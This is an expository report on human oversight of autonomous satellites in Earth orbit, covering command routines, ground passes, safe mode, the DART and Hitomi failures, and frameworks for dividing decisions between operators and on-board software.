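# Human Oversight and Trust in Autonomous Satellite Operations near Earth

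## How satellites near Earth are operated

Almost every satellite in Earth orbit flies without a crew. People in control centres on the ground set its goals, check its health and send it commands by radio, and software on board carries those commands out. In this report, an operator is a person who monitors or commands satellites, and the satellite owner is the company or agency that runs them. On some satellites the software also makes decisions itself, such as what to photograph or when to move out of the way of another object. Human oversight means setting limits on those decisions, following the results and stepping in when something goes wrong. Trust matters because operators rely on software whose work they mostly see only afterwards.

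A satellite mission has a space segment, which is the satellite, and a ground segment, which is everything on Earth that supports it. *HoneySat* (2025), a paper on decoy satellites for studying hackers, describes the control centre as a room of workstations where operators track the satellite and prepare and schedule its commands. Antennas at ground stations, often far from the control centre, communicate with the satellite by radio. Science missions usually add a second team that decides what to observe. In the typical layout in NASA's guide to ground systems for small satellites, this team has no direct link to the satellite and sends its requests through the control centre.

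### From request to execution

The basic routine has changed little since the first satellites, according to Poole, Bettinger and Reith (2021) in *Shifting Satellite Control Paradigms*. When a satellite comes into view of a receiving antenna, it sends down the data its instruments have collected, along with telemetry (readings of its own temperatures, voltages and equipment status). The control centre checks the telemetry for faults and decides whether the satellite needs new instructions. If it has to change its orbit, for example, one member of the team scripts the commands, several others review the script, and an operator sends it up at the next scheduled contact. The satellite then processes the commands and fires its thrusters. Poole and colleagues attribute this hands-on method to older satellites' limited computing power and to designs so specific to each owner that every satellite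 needed its own procedures.

Sakamoto (2026), in *Report on Earth Observation Missions and Ground Station Management*, describes day-to-day operations at the Tohoku University control centre in Japan, which by 2022 was handling up to eight small satellites daily through three ground stations. A user who wants a picture picks the target in a web service. The software calculates when the satellite will next pass over that place and proposes a session, a block of 10 to 30 minutes in which the satellite switches on its equipment, turns towards the target, takes the picture and switches the equipment off. Once the user confirms, the software fills in a command template with the time and coordinates and merges it with the day's other sessions into a single file. An operator makes the last checks, mainly on battery power and on-board memory, where each satellite has its own quirks. The file then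 goes up in one batch, and the satellite carries out the commands at their scheduled times. The satellite sends the picture down in a separate session.

Most of the waiting in this process comes from preparing and sending commands, not from the camera. Tohoku normally sends commands to each satellite once a day, and operators cannot add any while the satellite is out of contact. Finalising the command list takes about an hour. With one station that sees the satellite every twelve hours, a user can therefore request a picture between one and twelve hours ahead. According to *OrbitChain* (2025), a paper on processing images in orbit, a satellite may acknowledge its commands during the same contact or only in a later one.

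The layers of checking exist because a bad command can do lasting harm. Sakamoto warns that a flaw in the planned sequence could cripple a satellite's basic functions, and notes that one person often does most of the planning in the first days after launch, when time is shortest. Sakamoto estimates that the templates cut preparation time by up to 90 per cent. A person still does the final check, though automating it is a stated aim.

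### Ground passes

A ground pass is the period of minutes when a satellite is in view of a ground station and can exchange data with it. Geometry determines its length. The first group of satellites in Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, orbits at a height of 550 km. *The Parameters Comparison of the “Starlink” LEO Satellites Constellation* (2021) gives the standard formula for the time a satellite takes to complete one orbit, T = 2π√(r³/μ), where r is the distance from the Earth's centre and μ is a constant for the Earth's gravity, 398,600 km³/s². For a circular orbit at 550 km, with an Earth radius of 6,371 km, r is 6,921 km and T is about 5,730 seconds, or just under 96 minutes.

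A satellite in that orbit stays above a station's horizon for about 12 minutes when it passes straight overhead. When the satellite rises, the line from the station to it grazes the Earth's surface, so the station, the satellite and the Earth's centre form a right-angled triangle. The angle β at the centre satisfies cos β = 6,371/6,921, the ratio of the Earth's radius to the orbit's, so β is 23 degrees. The satellite stays above the horizon while it sweeps through twice that angle, 46 degrees out of 360, which takes 46/360 of 96 minutes. The Earth's rotation changes this time by less than a minute.

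In practice the usable time is shorter, because near the horizon hills and buildings block the view and the signal has to cross more air. Control stations usually work from about 10 degrees of elevation, the angle above the horizon. For a satellite at 550 km and elevation ε, the angle at the Earth's centre between the station and the satellite is 90° − ε − arcsin((6,371/6,921) cos ε). At 10 degrees of elevation this angle is 15 degrees, so an overhead pass covers an arc of 30 degrees and lasts about 8 minutes. Most passes do not go overhead and are shorter. *Efficient Transmission Scheme for LEO Satellite-Based NB-IoT* (2024) reports that even in an overhead pass, a satellite at 600 km spends nearly 9 of the 13 minutes below 30 degrees.

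A station typically gets six to eight such passes a day. Even eight passes of a full 8 minutes each would total only 64 minutes, or 4.4 per cent of the day, so an owner with a single station is out of contact with its satellite more than 95 per cent of the time. More stations help, especially at high latitudes, which satellites in near-polar orbits cross on nearly every circuit. Tohoku's network includes an antenna at Kiruna in northern Sweden for this reason.

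Distance hardly delays communication with satellites near Earth. Radio signals travel at about 300,000 km a second, so they reach a satellite at 550 km in about 2 milliseconds when it is overhead and 9 milliseconds when it is on the horizon. A geostationary satellite orbits at 35,786 km, in step with the Earth's rotation, so a station on the side of the planet facing it can stay in contact continuously. The signal takes about 120 milliseconds each way. A command to New Horizons, a probe that NASA's guide places 7 billion km from Earth, takes about six and a half hours to arrive, and the reply takes as long again. A deep-space probe has to act alone because any answer would arrive too late. An operator in contact with a low satellite gets an answer almost at once, so the difficulty is having enough antennas and people to contact every satellite that needs attention.

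Relay satellites can close the gaps. According to NASA's guide, a relay in geostationary orbit can give a low satellite full-time coverage, but the same radio delivers far less data through it. The relay can be ten times as far away as a ground station, and signal strength falls with the square of the distance. Relays in low orbit currently carry 9.6 kilobits a second or less, compared with 3 megabits or more for a small satellite transmitting directly to the ground. That is enough for short commands and alarms but poorly suited to images.

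### What already runs by itself

Since a low satellite spends most of its time out of contact with the ground, its designers have always had to let some functions run without people. The most basic is control of the satellite's attitude, the direction in which it faces. Sensors measure the attitude, the on-board computer compares it with the commanded direction, and spinning wheels or thrusters correct the difference. Nobody on the ground could do this by hand. Buchner (2025), in *Influence of Display Designs on Spaceflight Supervisory Control for Operations and Training*, points out that continuous control over a delayed link becomes unstable. This was one of the early reasons for supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and sends occasional commands while a computer steers in between. Stored command sequences, such as Tohoku's daily file, extend the same principle to hours of planned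 activity.

Fault handling is the third long-standing automatic function. Software on board monitors the satellite's readings and starts a prepared response when something looks wrong. The most severe response is safe mode, a minimal state in which the satellite secures power and contact and waits for help from the ground. The Air Force Safety Center's *Self Aid in Space* describes a typical case in which a wheel failure or software error upsets the attitude control. If nothing intervenes, the solar panels drift away from the Sun, the battery runs down and the satellite may lose the power to communicate. Safe mode interrupts this sequence early. On Integral, a European Space Agency (ESA) space telescope, it switches off all but the most basic functions and turns the solar panels to the Sun (ESA, 2023). The ground team then finds the cause and returns the satellite to normal operation.

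Satellites have responded to faults on their own since at least 2000. ESA's *Xmm-Newton's built-in watchdog is put to the test* (2000) reports that in April of that year, an X-ray telescope launched four months earlier detected a fault, turned its panels to the Sun and its antennas to the Earth, and alerted its controllers, for the third time since launch. Popular Science's *How ‘safe mode’ protects space telescopes like Hubble and TESS* explains that safe mode can be triggered by something as minor as a cosmic ray flipping a single bit of memory, and that operators also put a telescope into safe mode on purpose to protect it during a solar storm.

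Safe mode can fail, however, because it depends on working hardware. Integral's version needed thrusters, which last fired in 2020, so its team had to devise a version that didn't use them. A more serious failure occurred on Proba-3, an ESA mission in which two spacecraft fly in formation to create artificial solar eclipses. Over the weekend of 14–15 February 2026, a fault on one of them, the Coronagraph, set off a chain of events in which the spacecraft gradually lost its attitude and, according to ESA's *Work ongoing to restore contact with Proba-3's Coronagraph* (2026), could not enter safe mode as expected. Much as in the Air Force example, the solar panel no longer faced the Sun, and the battery drained quickly. The spacecraft dropped into what ESA's *Where is Proba-3's Coronagraph* (2026) calls survival mode, with minimal electronics running and no data going to the ground. It also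 drifted away from its partner, so operators first had to find it.

More than a month passed before a station in Spain picked up telemetry from Proba-3 again. Early in March, ESA was still investigating the root cause of the failure. ESA's *Proba-3’s Coronagraph is alive!* (2026), dated 19 March, reported that the spacecraft was stable and in safe mode, and DIYPhotography's *ESA’s Proba-3 Mission Returns to Capturing Artificial Solar Eclipses* later reported that observations had resumed. Safe mode is still useful in general and has saved many satellites, but this standard last resort depends on the satellite being able to point itself and communicate, and a single chain of faults left Proba-3 unable to do either.

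### Automation and autonomy

Attitude control, stored sequences and the usual kind of safe mode are all forms of automation, which means equipment or software that carries out pre-planned instructions. Autonomy is a system's ability to pursue goals by its own decisions, within authority that people have delegated and bounded. Both definitions draw on *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), which takes them partly from NASA. Tohoku's satellites are an example of automation, since they photograph the listed places at the listed times. A satellite that scans the sea, recognises a ship and chooses to photograph it is exercising autonomy, because nobody told it which ship to photograph or when.

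The line between automation and autonomy is less clear than the definitions suggest. Hobbs and colleagues list reactions to on-board faults among the uses of autonomy. Poole and colleagues reserve "automation" for repetitive tasks and use "autonomy" when a satellite can make changes with little or no human action, which would include safe mode. A more useful distinction is whether designers fixed the response beforehand. If so, engineers can in principle list every response and test each one before launch. This is much harder for a system that works out its own response to a situation its designers did not specify. The problem of trust is how far operators should rely on such a system.

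Satellite operations also differ in the role people play. A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, whereas a system with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. In Buchner's examples, orbital burns and the approach of one satellite to another usually have a human in the loop, who commands each step without steering directly. Earth-observation satellites that pick their own targets, such as ship movements, wildfires or harmful algal blooms, have humans on the loop, who may choose areas of interest beforehand, check the images and schedule follow-ups. Formal scales of autonomy distinguish more levels.

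A satellite can be autonomous and still have a human in the loop. For example, its software can plan an avoidance manoeuvre by its own reasoning but hold it until an operator agrees. In low orbit, the meaning of "in the loop" and "on the loop" also depends on ground passes. An operator in the loop who approves a burn in the morning may have no contact with the satellite when the burn starts in the afternoon, so the approval covers the command but not its execution. A supervisor on the loop can intervene only while a station or relay has the satellite in view. For the rest of the orbit, supervision consists of limits set in advance and a review afterwards.

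### More satellites than the routine can serve

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US non-profit, counted 2,666 active satellites in April 2020. *Satellite statistics* (2026), from the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's catalogue Jonathan's Space Pages, lists 17,316 on 26 November 2026, of which 11,177 were Starlink satellites. McDowell's earlier *Satellite statistics* (2026) for 7 February add up to about 14,540, so the total grew by 19 per cent in under ten months. ESA (2026) has a lower count, about 15,800 working satellites on 2 November. At McDowell's rate of growth, the difference in dates explains only about 230 of the roughly 1,500 satellites between the two counts. The rest presumably comes from different judgements about which satellites still work. By either count, the number of active satellites rose more than fivefold in under seven years.

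The work in the older routine grows roughly in proportion to the number of satellites. Tohoku allows an hour to finalise one command list, so if each of a thousand satellites needed that hour every day, their owner would need a thousand hours of skilled work daily. Poole and colleagues conclude that the human-in-the-loop method cannot manage constellations of that size without a large increase in staff, infrastructure and money. They expect people to move from daily hands-on control to an on-call role, with software reporting the exceptions. Hobbs and colleagues also think it infeasible to keep recruiting a control room of operators for each spacecraft, and researchers now study how many satellites one person can supervise.

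Manoeuvres add to the workload. Pultarova (2026), in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, reported that Starlink satellites made more than 355,000 avoidance manoeuvres in a year, or about 970 a day. Scripting, reviewing and sending each one by hand would require a disproportionately large staff.

Antennas are also scarce, at least in older networks. The US Space Force runs 19 of them around the world for launches and the daily control of government satellites. In 2023 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that this network had averaged 75 per cent use over a decade, above the 70 per cent that commercial providers treat as a sign they need more capacity. *Space Force Satellite Control Network Is In Urgent Need of Upgrades*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article on the same audit, reports that the network makes over 450 contacts a day. According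 to The Cipher Brief, the network's schedulers logged 15,780 conflicts between January 2021 and June 2022, about 29 a day, and had to decide by priority which contacts to move or cancel. Newer commercial networks have more spare capacity, and operators can rent antennas instead of owning them. But a person or a program still has to review the telemetry from each added contact.

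## Why satellites are seldom left to run themselves

A fully autonomous satellite would carry out its whole mission, from leaving the rocket to disposal, without any commands from the ground. NASA flew a spacecraft of this kind in 2005, and a US company plans another for 2027. Nearly every other owner keeps people on the ground who can send commands, although this is harder to sustain as fleets grow. Some of their reasons are practical, such as weak onboard computers, and better technology may remove them. But full autonomy would be undesirable even with better technology, chiefly because some mistakes in orbit are permanent and some harm other people's satellites.

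### The case for full autonomy

The most obvious advantage of autonomy is speed. Swift, a telescope that NASA launched in 2004, looked for gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes of high-energy radiation from distant galaxies. It had to locate each burst, radio the position to other observatories and turn its own telescopes towards it before the afterglow faded. According to S. Bradley Cenko, the mission's lead scientist, in *NASA's Swift space telescope crashes back to Earth after failed rescue attempt* (2026), this usually took about a minute. An operator waiting for the satellite's next pass over a ground station would often have been too late. Durrett's *Autonomy On Orbit*, an article for the satellite ground-systems company Kratos, gives a similar example from John Horack of Ohio State University, who helped build an earlier gamma-ray satellite. An automated network alerted other spacecraft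 to each burst, and some of them turned to the same patch of sky without waiting for instructions. Their observations helped to establish how far away the bursts are.

Gaps in contact make a fast response more important, because a fault can do its damage between passes, as Proba-3's did. Halliwell writes in *How AI is changing spacecraft and satellite operations* that waiting for a person to approve a response can take hours. Software on board can respond at once to a failing part or a wildfire below.

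People are also usually one of the larger costs of any complex enterprise, says Phillip Cunio, an engineering professor at George Mason University whom Durrett interviewed. If the same team could run fifty satellites as easily as one, a start-up could attempt a mission that only works with a constellation. Fleet size adds to the pressure to automate. Halliwell writes that even a mid-size constellation can face dozens of close-approach warnings a day, more than a team can evaluate one by one.

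Advocates of autonomy can also argue that people cause faults. A satellite that accepts no commands can't receive a mistyped number from an operator or be attacked through a command link.

Most of these arguments support letting software make more decisions, which does not require cutting the link to the ground. Swift's software chose when to turn the satellite, which still accepted commands from the ground for more than twenty years. Only the final portion of the staff savings and the protection from bad commands depend on having nobody who can intervene. The people quoted here in favour of autonomy do not go that far. Halliwell has reason to be enthusiastic, as a partner in a firm that invests in space companies, but he expects operators to set the rules, review anomalies and step in when something looks wrong. Cunio sees no clear path to "no or very limited human involvement". Horack expects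 some human command even ten years from now.

### What better technology may fix

Satellites have weak computers. Cunio says that any processor in orbit is several generations behind the leading ones on the ground, so on-board decisions will always have some limits. But many decisions need little computing power, and the hardware keeps improving. Halliwell reports that the US Air Force Research Laboratory has let a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples, control a satellite's attitude in orbit with no human in the loop. A slow computer did not cause either of the accidents that the US and Japanese space agencies investigated in detail, DART in 2005 and Hitomi in 2016. Weak hardware is mainly a reason to run demanding software on the ground and send up the results, which requires a communications link but not necessarily a person.

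Missing information is harder to solve. Cunio points out that a satellite with only occasional contact may not have the latest data available on Earth. Those data include tracking measurements that show which other objects are coming close. Relay satellites can already carry short messages to satellites in low orbit, so this gap should shrink, but only for satellites that can receive them.

Owners also get few chances to practise. In Payload's *Fuel Constraints Impact Uptake of Autonomy In Orbit, Colonel Says*, US Space Force colonel Owen Stephens compares satellites with aircraft. Pilots fly exercises, which teach them how their planes respond and which tasks are worth automating. A satellite has only the fuel it took to orbit, so its operators save it, and Stephens says "we're scared to use our satellites". This caution keeps owners from collecting the evidence that would justify less of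 it. Simulation, refuelling in orbit and trials in which software only records what it would have done can each help, though how far to believe such tests is a separate question. Like weak computers, scarce practice makes full autonomy impractical for now but doesn't show that it would be a bad idea.

### Faults that nobody foresaw

Designers can prepare responses only to the faults they foresee. The rest have traditionally been left to people on the ground, who can study the telemetry, discuss it and try unplanned fixes. A recent case near Earth shows what this approach can achieve and where its limits are.

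By 2025 the Swift telescope was losing height faster than expected because strong solar activity had made the thin air around it denser. It had no thrusters to raise its orbit. NASA gave the Arizona company Katalyst Space $30 million to build a spacecraft, LINK, that would grip the telescope with robotic arms and push it back up. Swift had no fittings to grip, and Katalyst had less than a year. *Katalyst's LINK On Its Way to Reboost Swift* (2026) reports that LINK launched on 3 July 2026 and that NASA described the mission as high-risk and high-reward.

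About a week later, a switch failed in the power supply to LINK's reaction wheels, which control its orientation. Smith (2026), in *Swift Rescue Mission May Not Have Succeeded, But No Regrets*, quotes the mission's principal investigator, Kieran Wilson, on what followed. Katalyst changed the software and its procedures to work around the failure. Then a thruster valve stopped responding, the spacecraft began to spin, and another power switch failed. After 72 hours of spinning, two of the three wheels no longer worked, and LINK had temporarily lost communications and restarted its main systems. According to *Swift Reboost Mission Encounters Setback*, the company planned to stop the spin with the electric thrusters LINK carried for changing its orbit.

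The effort partly worked. NASA called off the capture on 19 August because of the continuing attitude problem (Low, 2026, *NASA Updates Next Steps for Commercial Swift Boost Mission*), but the team still fired all three electric thrusters, steered the spacecraft to within 12 to 15 km of Swift and unfolded LINK's three arms (Dinner, *LINK spacecraft gets close to NASA's Swift Observatory*). LINK burned up on 25 September and Swift on 4 November.

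The people did not save the mission either, and a capable enough program might one day find such workarounds itself for some faults. But a program on board shares the spacecraft's power supply, computer and sensors, and LINK's power supply kept failing. A team on the ground still has electricity when the satellite loses power. Better software on the satellite will not remove this advantage, though a program running on the ground would also have it.

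The failure is weak evidence about how far owners should trust autonomous software. A hardware problem stopped the mission before LINK could attempt a capture, so its software for approaching and gripping another spacecraft was never tested in a real capture.

### DART: no way to send a command

NASA's DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology), unrelated to the later asteroid-impact mission of the same name, is the clearest case of a spacecraft that nobody could help. NASA launched it on 15 April 2005 to find MUBLCOM, an old but working communications satellite, and perform proximity operations, meaning deliberate manoeuvres close to another spacecraft. The mission was meant to last 24 hours without help from the ground. The designers gave DART no means of receiving commands, which NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* calls "philosophically consistent"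 with demonstrating autonomy. However, much of the software was a timed sequence of fixed commands adapted from a rocket, so DART had little ability to adapt to anything unexpected, even though it was operating without human control.

The trouble began with DART's navigation software, which kept a running estimate of the spacecraft's position and speed and compared it with readings from a GPS receiver. If the two differed too much, the software discarded its estimate and started again from the receiver's readings. The receiver's speed reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres a second, which would add up to a position error of 108 metres over three minutes if uncorrected. Each restart brought the speed error back, and the software restarted about every three minutes for the whole mission.

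Engineers had known about the faulty speed reading, but the DART team never applied the fix. The simulations before launch missed the problem because they assumed the receiver measured speed perfectly. The team had also made a late change to the gain, the setting that determines how much weight the software gives to measurements relative to its own estimate. The new value gave the estimate too much weight, so the calculations could never settle after the first restart. With launch close, the team did not test the change properly. The investigators found that the original setting would have ended the cycle of restarts.

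People on the ground noticed an irregularity in the navigation before DART began its close approach. Then they saw the spacecraft using far more fuel than planned, because it was constantly firing its thrusters to correct errors that were partly not real. They could see that the mission would probably end early but could do nothing to prevent it.

The collision came from a second weakness. DART carried a laser sensor that could measure the direction of MUBLCOM and the distance to it. The software would start using the distance only after DART had passed through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind the target. DART missed the sphere by less than two metres. From then on, the software used increasingly accurate directions from the sensor but no distance, so DART lined itself up with MUBLCOM without a reliable distance to it. The collision-avoidance function started 83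 seconds before impact, but it took its position and speed from the same faulty navigation. DART hit MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres a second, while its software calculated that the target was 130 metres away and that DART was moving backwards at 0.3 metres a second.

MUBLCOM survived and resumed operating after an automatic reset. DART's software retired the spacecraft a few minutes later because it calculated that the fuel was almost gone, although about 30 per cent remained. The mission cost $110 million and met none of its 14 requirements for proximity operations.

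With a command link, the ground team could have told DART to stay back as soon as its navigation and fuel use looked wrong. That would probably have prevented the collision, but saving the mission would have been much harder. The investigators calculated that the unused fuel would have given the mission only some extra minutes, and to break the cycle of restarts somebody would have had to find the bad setting and correct it within hours. People could have helped in the hours before the collision, when the readings were already odd and there was still time to wait, but they could not have helped much in the last minute and a half, since nobody on the ground knew at the time that DART had hit anything.

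The published overview lists poor testing, lack of experience, schedule pressure and weak oversight among the root causes, but not DART's missing command link. (NASA withheld the full report under export rules.) It recommends that future spacecraft of this type have a collision sensor independent of their main navigation. An advocate of full autonomy can fairly conclude that a well-built DART would have needed no operator. But the ability to intervene is most useful against design mistakes that have not yet been found, and the team thought it had built DART well enough to launch.

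### Hitomi: people on both sides of the failure

The loss of Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray telescope, shows that commands from the ground can introduce errors. Japan's space agency, JAXA, launched the telescope on 17 February 2016, and operators could send it commands about five times a day from their main station at Uchinoura. It broke apart on 26 March, just as the team finished checking its instruments. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the sequence of events. Times below are in Japanese time.

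Hitomi worked out its orientation from two kinds of instrument. A gyroscope unit measured how fast the satellite was turning, quickly but with a small error that accumulated. A star tracker, a camera that compares stars with a catalogue, was slower but did not drift, so the software used it to estimate the gyroscopes' error and subtract it. The software restarted this estimate after each turn to a new target. The designers let the estimate jump to a high value at first because it then settled faster and left more time for observing, and until then it had always come back down.

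On 26 March Hitomi started a turn at the end of a pass and finished it out of contact. At about 04:10 the star tracker dropped out just after restarting, and the error estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees an hour. The satellite was pointing steadily, but the software calculated that it was rotating and used the reaction wheels to compensate, which made Hitomi rotate. The star tracker soon recovered, but its reading already differed from the software's by more than one degree, a gap that takes under three minutes to develop at that rate. The designers had programmed the software to ignore the star tracker whenever the gap was that large.

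No other check on board caught Hitomi's error about its orientation. The satellite had a Sun sensor, but its accurate field of view was 20 degrees and Hitomi could normally tilt up to 30 degrees from the Sun. The designers worried that the sensor would trigger safe mode unnecessarily and interrupt observations, so they used the Sun angle calculated by the software instead, which was wrong because it relied on the same faulty orientation estimate. They also discussed an automatic alarm for when the software kept ignoring the star tracker. They left it out because ground staff could watch for this, but nobody explained clearly enough to the staff what to do.

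Three passes over stations in Spain and Australia followed, at 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52. Each time, the telemetry showed the wrong attitude and unusual temperatures, and in the two daylight passes it also showed low power. By the first pass Hitomi had turned by about 36 degrees. The stations were only measuring its distance, and the ground team made no special response. Meanwhile, the wheels were spinning faster and faster. Magnetic coils that push against the Earth's field should have slowed them, but the coils work properly only if the software has the right attitude. At the last pass the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds of angular momentum, out of a permitted 120.

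A few minutes after that pass ended, the wheels reached their limit and Hitomi switched to a safe mode that uses thrusters. The safe mode should have stopped the rotation and turned the solar panels to the Sun, but the thrusters sped up the rotation because operators had sent up the wrong settings four weeks earlier.

Hitomi needed new thruster settings because it had unfolded a long boom, which changed its balance. JAXA and its support company decided on this update on 25 February, outside the written plan. A company operator doing the job for the first time copied numbers from one software tool into another and left in minus signs that should have been removed. The tools were for the developers' own use and had no manual. Another operator was asked orally to run the simulator but was not told that the new settings needed checking. JAXA did not confirm that anyone had checked them, and they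 were uploaded on 28 February. From then on, firing the thrusters to slow the spin could speed it up instead, but nobody could see this until the thrusters were needed.

Before the switch, Hitomi was turning at about 0.006 degrees a second. JAXA calculated that its solar panels would snap off at around 150 degrees a second, some 25,000 times as fast. JAXA estimated that the satellite broke up at about 10:37, and US trackers later followed 11 pieces.

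People could have prevented the loss at several points. A simulator run in February would very probably have exposed the bad settings, because the thrusters accelerated the satellite when JAXA simulated them afterwards. The abnormal telemetry began nearly five hours before the break-up, but stopping the rotation in that time would have been awkward because every contact went through the stations abroad. JAXA's designers could also have kept the automatic alarm.

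Hitomi is at least as good evidence against relying on people as it is for keeping them in control. The ground team missed the satellite's slow rotation, and an operator's mistake turned it into a fatal one. If Hitomi had been unable to receive commands, it would never have received the bad settings. It would have needed correct settings for the unfolded boom before launch, and JAXA concluded that designers should consider preparing such settings in advance.

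JAXA blamed the working arrangements rather than the operator who left in the minus signs, writing that human error is difficult to eliminate and that satellite operations should allow for it. Staff had rehearsed only launch day and normal operations, procedures changed daily, and the company was overloaded. For the software, JAXA recommended that a satellite unable to use its star tracker check its attitude against something independent, such as its Sun sensor or the power from its panels. For operators, it recommended that nobody send up new settings without first testing them in a simulator.

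The missing alarm is the part of the story that applies most readily elsewhere. The designers left a check out of the software because people were supposed to do it, but nobody made sure those people knew. People can serve as a safeguard only if they are assigned the task and have the information and time to do it.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone, and harm to others

Pointing a telescope at the wrong star wastes a few minutes, but a mistaken thruster burn uses up fuel for good, and a collision can leave fragments in orbit for years. Horack similarly says in Durrett's article that a false alarm is acceptable when it only turns a telescope, but not when it leads a satellite to recommend that the military use force. Better software will not remove this objection to autonomy, because even excellent software will sometimes be wrong.

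People make irreversible mistakes too, and waiting can be one of them. If a satellite is about to collide with another object while its operator is asleep, the cautious choice is for the satellite to move. Software limits, such as a minimum fuel reserve, can also prevent some permanent mistakes. Irreversibility therefore justifies requiring a person's approval for some decisions, mainly where there is time to ask, but gives little reason to require it for all of them.

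Mistakes in orbit also affect people who never agreed to the risk. *From frontier to feedback loop* (Sun, 2026) cites ESA figures for January 2026 of more than 54,000 tracked objects larger than 10 cm and an estimated 1.2 million fragments between 1 and 10 cm, with collision speeds of up to 14 or 15 km a second. At 14 km a second, a 1 cm aluminium ball weighing about 1.4 grams has about the same energy as a 1.4-tonne car at 50 km an hour. An owner who leaves a satellite unsupervised saves money, while others bear part of the risk. Sun notes that the rules of orbit are largely voluntary, and it is often unclear who would pay for damage.

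Fast software may protect neighbouring satellites better than a slow control room during routine avoidance, but full autonomy is still undesirable, however well the software works. Another owner may want to agree on which satellite will move, or to warn of a fault that only an outsider can see. An owner with no command link cannot promise what its satellite will do next.

A satellite's goals can also change. NASA planned a two-year mission for Swift and used the telescope for more than twenty. When it began to sink, the team at Penn State University kept reorienting it to reduce drag, according to Smith. Operators switched off its instruments in February 2026 to help it stay in orbit until LINK arrived, and Dinner reports that they turned two of the three back on in late August, after the rescue had failed. Nobody could have written those instructions in 2004. Software might have carried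 them out without help, but somebody still had to decide that a few more months in orbit mattered more than the observations.

### The price of keeping someone available

Supervising spacecraft far from Earth is difficult in ways that money cannot fix. Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch* notes that a signal takes between 4 and 24 minutes to reach Mars, and that the crewed Artemis II spacecraft lost contact for about 40 minutes as it passed behind the Moon in April 2026. It argues that even at such distances, people should set a spacecraft's purpose and limits and decide beforehand what it may do alone.

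Near Earth, signal delay is negligible and another pass usually comes within hours. Most satellites need a radio to send down their data anyway, and a command receiver adds little expense. The larger expense is staff, since covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. This is a serious cost for a company with a single satellite, although it can leave nights to safe mode if it accepts slower help. For an operator with a thousand satellites, the same post takes about ten minutes of work per satellite each week.

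A thousand satellites produce more problems than one person can handle, so Cunio suggests choosing the size of the team for the worst case, when the most satellites need attention at short notice. Software can still handle nearly everything and call a person for the rest. Dismissing that last person saves little, and a fault like the one in DART's navigation can then end the whole mission. The security argument for having no command link is weak for a similar reason. Encryption and authentication can keep most intruders out of the link, and an owner without one cannot correct a software flaw after launch.

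### AstroForge's mission without commands

AstroForge, a US firm that hopes to mine asteroids, nevertheless plans to launch a spacecraft, Autonomy-1, in 2027 and run its whole mission after separation "without a single command from the ground". Wall (2026) reports in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* that it will fly in Earth orbit and send telemetry down but receive nothing. AstroForge's staff will be able to watch but not act, like DART's ground team.

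The company calls this a first, but that depends on what counts as completing a mission. DART also flew without ground commands and completed its own departure and retirement, although it failed at its main task.

AstroForge has a better reason than most to try flying without commands, because it works in deep space, where contact is slow and difficult. It has already lost a spacecraft there, Odin, in 2025. In Earth orbit, the company has chosen to go without commands for the test, and a command link would be cheap to add. Its preparation is also more careful than DART's in one respect. Its autonomy software, Solo, is to fly first on another spacecraft, DeepSpace-2, in shadow mode, running on live data and recording its decisions without carrying them out, so that engineers can compare them with what people did. DART's late gain change was never properly tested, even on the ground.

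Those were the plans in September 2026. If Autonomy-1 succeeds, it will be good evidence that software can manage one spacecraft through one mission without human help, which would make full autonomy look less impractical than it did. It would do less to answer the objections about other people's satellites. Autonomy-1 has no receiver for commands, so it could not act on a warning from the ground. If another satellite were on course to collide with it, AstroForge could only ask that satellite's owner to move it.

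## Which decisions people keep and which the satellite makes

Most owners divide decisions between people and software. A satellite may switch off a failing heater by itself, for example, but wait for a person to decide whether it should dock with another spacecraft. AstroForge, however, plans to leave every decision after separation to its software. Researchers and engineers have devised several scales that describe how decisions are divided, but these don't determine who should make a given decision. That depends mainly on how much time there is, what could go wrong, and whether the person or the software knows more.

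### Three ways to describe shared control

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the best-known scale in 1978, in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the form that later authors usually repeat, its ten levels are roughly these:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
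3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
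10. The computer decides everything and ignores the person.

A human in the loop corresponds to level 5 or lower, and a human on the loop to levels 6 and 7. The upper levels combine what the person learns with whether the person can intervene, so AstroForge's Autonomy-1 is hard to place. It will send telemetry to the ground, as at level 7, but accept no commands, as at level 10.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model that divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. On a satellite that looks for ships, a camera scans the sea, software picks out the ships, a person or a program chooses which ship to photograph, and the attitude control system turns the satellite. An owner could automate everything except the choice of ship. Parasuraman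 and colleagues advised designers to consider first how each option would affect the operator's performance, including workload and loss of skill, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be.

The third description comes from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint effort of space agencies and industry. Its standard *Space segment operability* (2025), the current revision of ECSS-E-ST-70-11C, defines four levels of autonomy for carrying out a mission. At E1 the ground controls the satellite in real time, and the satellite stores commands only for safety. At E2 the satellite carries out a schedule that people prepared, like Tohoku's daily file. At E3 it adapts to events, for example by starting a stored procedure when a sensor reading changes. At E4 people give it goals and it revises its own plan to meet them.

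ECSS treats faults separately. The previous edition, ECSS (2008), named two levels. At F1 the satellite isolates the failed equipment, puts itself in a safe state and reports to the ground. At F2 it also switches to a working configuration and resumes its mission. The 2025 revision drops these labels but keeps both kinds of response and arranges them in a hierarchy. Software first tries to solve a problem where it occurs, perhaps by repeating a failed message between two units. If that fails, the problem passes to the next level up, and the highest level is the ground.

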